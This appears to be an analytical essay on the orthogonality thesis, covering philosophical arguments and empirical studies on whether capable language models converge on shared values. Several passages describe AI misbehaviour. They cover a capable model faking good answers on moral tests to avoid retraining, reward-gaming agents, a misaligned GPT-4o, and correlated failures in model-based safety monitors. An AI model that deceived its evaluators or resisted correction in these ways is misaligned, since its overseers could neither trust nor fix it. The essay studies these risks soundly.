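The name is easy to misread because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. The forum essay *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the possibility claim and then talking as though they had shown that intelligence and goals are independent. In a small poll by the essay's author, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that the two have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility instead.

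A correlation between capability and values would be direct evidence against the claim that the two are independent, as long as the values researchers measure reflect the models' goals. It would be only indirect evidence against the claim that all values are equally easy to build into a model, since one set of values may keep appearing either because it is easier to build or because developers want it. It would be hardly any evidence against the claim that a capable model could have any values, since values that few existing models have may still be possible to build.

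### Arguments that almost any combination is possible

The oldest support comes from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including facts about what people call good, and still have making paperclips as its only goal.

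Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

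In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, tried to support the thesis by describing how one could construct the agents that must be possible if it is true. He first excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to use. He then started with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns to maximise whatever reward signal it receives. AIXI is incomputable, so nobody could run it. But an imaginary agent with AIXI's powers and any of the remaining goals could try to design a machine that would pursue the same goal in the real world. If it could succeed, such a machine is possible.

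Armstrong's argument about machines we might build ourselves relies on oracles, systems that accurately answer questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose we connected a superintelligent oracle to a machine of ordinary human ability whose goal was to produce paperclips. The machine could query the oracle about the consequences of each available action and pick the one that produced the most paperclips. Together, the two would be a superintelligence with the goal of producing paperclips. Anyone who denies that this is possible has to explain why a system could answer questions about consequences for one purpose but not another.

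*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* objects to arguments based on AIXI. AIXI's performance depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, roughly the language it uses to describe the world, and a bad choice can make it perform arbitrarily badly. So its intelligence depends on more than it seems to. This weakens AIXI as an example, but the oracle argument doesn't use AIXI, and an agent's dependence on its language or body is different from a dependence on its goals.

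A more damaging criticism is that Armstrong argues mainly against the idea that every superintelligence must end up with one of a few goals. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* points out that even if this idea is false, intelligence and goals could still be strongly related in practice. Armstrong partly concedes this, writing that real developers will probably aim at a narrow range of goals and that the thesis is mainly a warning to them that intelligence won't guarantee good ones.

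### Would a superintelligence discover morality and obey it?

The main philosophical objection combines three premises:

1. There are objective moral facts (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would learn them.
3. An agent that knows what is right is motivated to do it (moral internalism).

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it held, and the moral motivation were strong enough to override other desires, a paperclip maximiser would give up its goal once it became intelligent enough. That would contradict the possibility claim as well as the weaker ones. But all three premises have to be true, and philosophers dispute them.

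In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung cites survey figures showing that about 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study what morality is, accept or lean towards moral realism, and 41% accept or lean towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both. Dung thinks the real figure must be lower, because realists are more likely to reject internalism. In addition, many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

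Dung's main reply applies even to strong internalism. A strong internalist can accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but would say that the professor is only using moral words, without making genuine moral judgements. By the same reasoning, a machine could write superb essays on why killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. Strong internalism would imply only that the machine had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, so it doesn't rule out the danger.

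This reply seems right. To answer it, a defender of the objection would need to show that a machine without genuine moral judgement would also be worse at planning or science. The philosopher Peter Railton argues something like this. He suggests that people develop their sensitivity to moral and non-moral features of a situation together. Dung cites Railton's argument, which draws partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Railton claims only that moral abilities may be hard to remove without damaging other abilities, not that an amoral superintelligence is impossible. Even if his argument is correct, it therefore bears on equal ease and independence.

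Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's example that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence that intelligence brings moral insight, because many great scientists at the time were Jewish and had obvious reasons to oppose the regime. Armstrong lists gifted scientists who did evil things, including Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii.

*Against Coercion* (2026), a recent version of the realist argument, claims that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt them whatever its designers want. But it also says that moral agents can break moral rules, unlike physical objects, which must obey physical laws. If so, the paper needs a further reason to expect that an AI won't break moral rules. Requiring the AI to be a genuine moral agent also assumes much of what is in dispute.

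Acting on the objective moral facts might also be bad for humans. Häggström cites Bostrom's scenario in which the correct morality is to maximise pleasure. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then replace human brains with matter arranged to feel more pleasure per kilogram.

### Petersen's case for an ethical superintelligence

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to reach an optimistic conclusion without assuming moral realism. The argument has five steps:

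1. Nobody can program a complex goal in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn it.
2. Learning a final goal means looking for coherence among possible versions of the goal and everything else the agent believes.
3. A coherent agent takes account of the goals of its future selves and successors.
4. It should treat its predecessors in the same way, including its human designers and, through them, other people.
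5. Making everyone's goals cohere is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

Even a goal as simple as making paperclips needs interpretation. A programmer can't settle in advance every question about what counts as a paperclip, such as whether a staple does, or a paperclip 20 nanometres long, or one that will never hold paper because all the paper has been made into paperclips. The machine therefore has to work out what the goal means. If it asked why its designers wanted paperclips, it would presumably stop making them well before there was no one left to use them.

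The third step relies on software's ability to copy and alter itself. When a program has a thousand slightly different copies, there may be no sharp line between its own future and somebody else's. Petersen thinks this would push a machine towards treating other people's goals as equal to its own.

The argument's weakest step is from understanding other people's goals to adopting them. A machine may have good reason to study its designers' intentions when its instructions are unclear, but a person can study a rival's intentions just as carefully without adopting them. Coherence doesn't rule out cruelty either. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula, a tyrant who wants as much suffering as possible.

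Language models fit the first step of the argument well, since nobody writes down a full definition of helpfulness and models learn it from examples. They provide less support for the later steps. When Berdoz and colleagues trained copies of a model to argue for opposed political views, nothing in the training made any copy take the other side's goals into account.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30%. If the five steps in the argument were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 79% (0.79⁵ ≈ 0.31). Petersen also makes an exception for goals simple enough to program exactly, such as making objects of one precisely specified shape. A superintelligence with such a goal could still be very dangerous.

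### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that the thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal, but they object to the usual argument that people build on it. According to that argument, AI could destroy humanity because a superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and because any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon argue that this uses "intelligence" in two senses. The thesis is about instrumental intelligence, but in their view a machine could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and see it in a wider setting.

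A chess program can beat any human and still be harmless, because it has no information about anything except the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that electricity, money and its opponent's health all affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could realise all this would not also consider whether winning at chess was worth it. People do ask such questions, and sometimes change their goals as a result.

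Häggström replies that the machine could ask the question, but it would need some standard to answer it. If all it wants is to win games, it can only judge a change of goal by how many games it would win, and by that standard the change is usually a mistake. Arbital gives a human parallel. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he could foresee that more people would die if he took it.

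A machine may sometimes have reason to change its own goal. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip maximiser adopts nature conservation as its goal, and promises 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips. This decision still needs only instrumental intelligence, so Häggström concludes that the argument for AI risk can use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout.

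Häggström admits that this defence is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal. Today's language models may not have one. Trhlik and colleagues found that models ranked many outcomes differently depending on whether they were writing an essay or a news article, which is not how a mind with one clear goal would behave. Such a system might have no settled standard for rejecting a new goal. Müller and Cannon's picture of a mind that reconsiders its aims may fit it better, though it would not necessarily change them for the better.

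### Arguments from evolution and competition

Several recent writers accept that strange minds are possible but doubt that we should expect them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is never neutral, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It therefore calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. The observation about organisms is plausible, but it doesn't establish which values must come with intelligence. A language model learns what its training rewards, and developers can reward many different things.

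The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts convergence on valuing intelligence and a wide range of options for their own sake, rather than on human morality. It argues that a machine devoted to paperclips would have to keep translating that goal into new terms as its understanding of physics improved, while rivals with the predicted values would not, and would tend to win. A reader objects in a comment that ants do very well with little intelligence, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones.

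The essay's theory predicts that capable systems will seek more capability. It has no obvious implication for their views on abortion or taxes, so the convergence that political questionnaires seem to show is not the kind it predicts. Held and colleagues found that larger base models more often endorsed gaining influence and improving themselves, but even these models were small, and they had not competed with one another.

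A more cautious philosophy paper, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), takes the thesis to mean that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. That version of the thesis supports the modest conclusion that we shouldn't be extremely confident about a system's goals before releasing it.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that language models understand morality and ordinary instructions well, so they are less likely than the imagined paperclip maximiser to carry out a badly worded order with disastrous results. This is a fair criticism of the simplest paperclip story, but it doesn't settle whether a model would be motivated to act on what it understands.

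### Knowing, saying and acting

Bostrom's thesis is about final goals, which would affect what an agent did across many situations, including when nobody was checking. A questionnaire records what a model says, and a good score usually requires some knowledge of what people approve of. A model can know what people value without sharing those values, and it can say that it shares them without acting on them.

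A paperclip maximiser that understood people well could pass most moral tests. It could predict which answers people would like, and it would have a reason to give them if a bad answer might lead its developers to retrain it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that agents with misaligned goals may have an incentive to deceive us about them. So we would expect agreement on questionnaires both from capable models that share good values and from capable models that only know what to say. A questionnaire therefore couldn't rule out hidden misaligned goals, whether or not current models have them.

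*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models 3,000 everyday dilemmas and a standard questionnaire about their values. The models made almost identical choices in the dilemmas, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair, but their questionnaire answers differed considerably. The values the models declared in the questionnaire only weakly matched the values behind their choices, and the same was true of 47 human participants.

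Reasoning doesn't reliably make models act on their stated values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used 4,941 scenarios in which models stated their values, reasoned about a situation and then wrote what they would say in it. The dialogue often didn't match the stated values, even when the model had reasoned explicitly. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue improved the match more than intervening in the reasoning did. This is a problem for the argument that better reasoning leads models to shared values, since conclusions that don't affect conduct are not goals in Bostrom's sense.

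*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles that four models endorsed with their choices in particular situations. Minor changes to the prompt's format could often reverse a choice, so some of the apparent gap between principle and action may be ordinary instability.

All three studies still use text. Choosing what to do in a described dilemma is closer to action than agreeing with a slogan, but the choice has no consequences for the model or the world. Wang and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing action by having each model start on the tasks it had chosen. Better evidence would come from models working for days with real tools, particularly when a bad choice would help them finish and they had no sign that anyone was watching.

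### What the experiments show about each claim

Researchers have produced several capable models with aberrant values, and even one such model supports the possibility claim. The clearest example is a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code. However, it supports the claim only at GPT-4o's level of ability, and it doesn't clearly have a final goal because it gives harmful answers only some of the time.

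A trend among ordinary models cannot refute the possibility claim. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on decisions from science fiction, suggests that its results challenge the thesis because general intelligence seems to bring common sense. But those models learned from text written by people with common sense. Their good answers are evidence that this kind of training is less likely to produce a literal-minded paperclip maximiser, but they don't show that intelligence produced the values or that the models have them.

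Models trained on human text probably don't learn all views equally easily. Some views seem to be the default, as the left-leaning answers of Gab's Arya suggest. *orthogonality is expensive* gives a more general reason to expect this, arguing that a fully general system needs far more resources than one specialised for recurring patterns. Still, giving a model different political views seems to take little extra training. Rozado moved GPT-3.5 to the right with a tiny fraction of the text that pre-training requires. If intelligence itself made such changes harder, we would expect the training needed to rise steeply with capability, but no study has measured this so far.

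The independence claim is false if it means that capability and measured values are uncorrelated. In Takemoto's crash dilemmas, for example, larger models gave answers closer to people's. But the claim can also mean that capability has no effect of its own once the training text and post-training are fixed. Held and colleagues fixed the source of the text and found that some answers still changed with scale, but only in small base models. The question is still open for large assistants.

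A rough calculation shows how little convergence among similar models should change our minds. Suppose that you give a 20% chance to the theory that capability leads models to one set of values whatever their training. If the theory is true, you would be 95% sure of seeing today's leading models agree. If it is false, you might still be 80% sure, because they share data and training aims. After seeing them agree, your belief should rise only to:

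0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80) ≈ 0.23

Suppose a developer succeeds in deliberately giving a capable model different values. If you thought this had a 20% chance of happening if the theory is true and an 80% chance if it is false, your confidence in the theory should fall from 23% to about 7%. These numbers are invented, but deliberate attempts to build exceptions are much more informative than tests of another group of similar models.

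Häggström credits Armstrong with the suggestion that a self-improving machine's goals might settle at one of a limited number of points, depending on where they started. This falls between the view that such a machine could have any goals and the view that all such machines would end up with the same ones. Language models may be a little like this, since narrow training can shift many attitudes at once. If so, developers would have less freedom to choose a model's goals than the thesis suggests, but the starting point would still matter a great deal.

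### The best case on each side

Supporters of the thesis can point out that the same abilities easily serve different goals. Dung notes that in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some results more than others, developers can change the reward and get a system that excels at something else. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended, so a system can be good at earning a reward even if the reward isn't sensible. Researchers have also trained models to hold opposed views. Given this evidence, it is hard to see why intelligence would force a mind towards one goal. Dung concedes that we don't yet know whether such varied rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

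The strongest criticism of the thesis accepts its claim about what is possible but argues that the claim has little practical importance. The most capable general systems learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and nearly all their developers want them to be helpful and safe, so they are not a random sample of possible minds. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* argues that superintelligent descendants of language models would therefore carry the deep structure of human values, and that the thesis is almost certainly wrong as a prediction about them. Even the misaligned GPT-4o behaved like a recognisable human or science-fiction villain, which fits the idea that training on human text limits how alien a model's values become.

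This argument is serious but justifies less optimism than its defenders claim. Human writing contains cruelty and fanaticism as well as kindness, so a model can have values within the human range and still be dangerous. The argument also depends on how developers build future systems. If more of a system's ability comes from rewards for completing tasks and less from imitating people, its goals may depend less on the text it was first trained on.

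### What real convergence would mean for safety

If greater capability brought good values, safety would be easier. A malicious developer would struggle to build a powerful model that shared their aims, and accidents in training would tend to correct themselves as models became more capable. But the same tendency would make the values hard to change if they turned out to be wrong. *Against Coercion* treats natural alignment as the opposite of control because the AI would follow objective values whether or not its designers agreed.

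Models could also agree because they share the same mistakes. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that evolution shaped our moral beliefs for reasons that have little to do with whether those beliefs are true. If some widespread human beliefs are wrong, models that copy them will be wrong in the same way. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to alignment, which would presumably weigh several moral views instead of letting one decide everything.

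Shared mistakes matter especially when developers use one model to check another. Suppose five models decide by majority vote whether a request is dangerous, and each misjudges 10% of dangerous requests. The majority will be wrong about less than 1% of these requests if the models' errors are independent, but about 10% if all five make the same errors. In the second case, the wrong decisions will also look especially reliable because the vote will be unanimous.

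Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that better performance also makes a system more moral. More capable models are better at working out which answers people want, so their answers to moral questionnaires could converge and strengthen that assumption even if their conduct had not improved. A company might then give a new model more freedom because it scored well on moral tests, even though its greater ability is a reason to test its behaviour more carefully.
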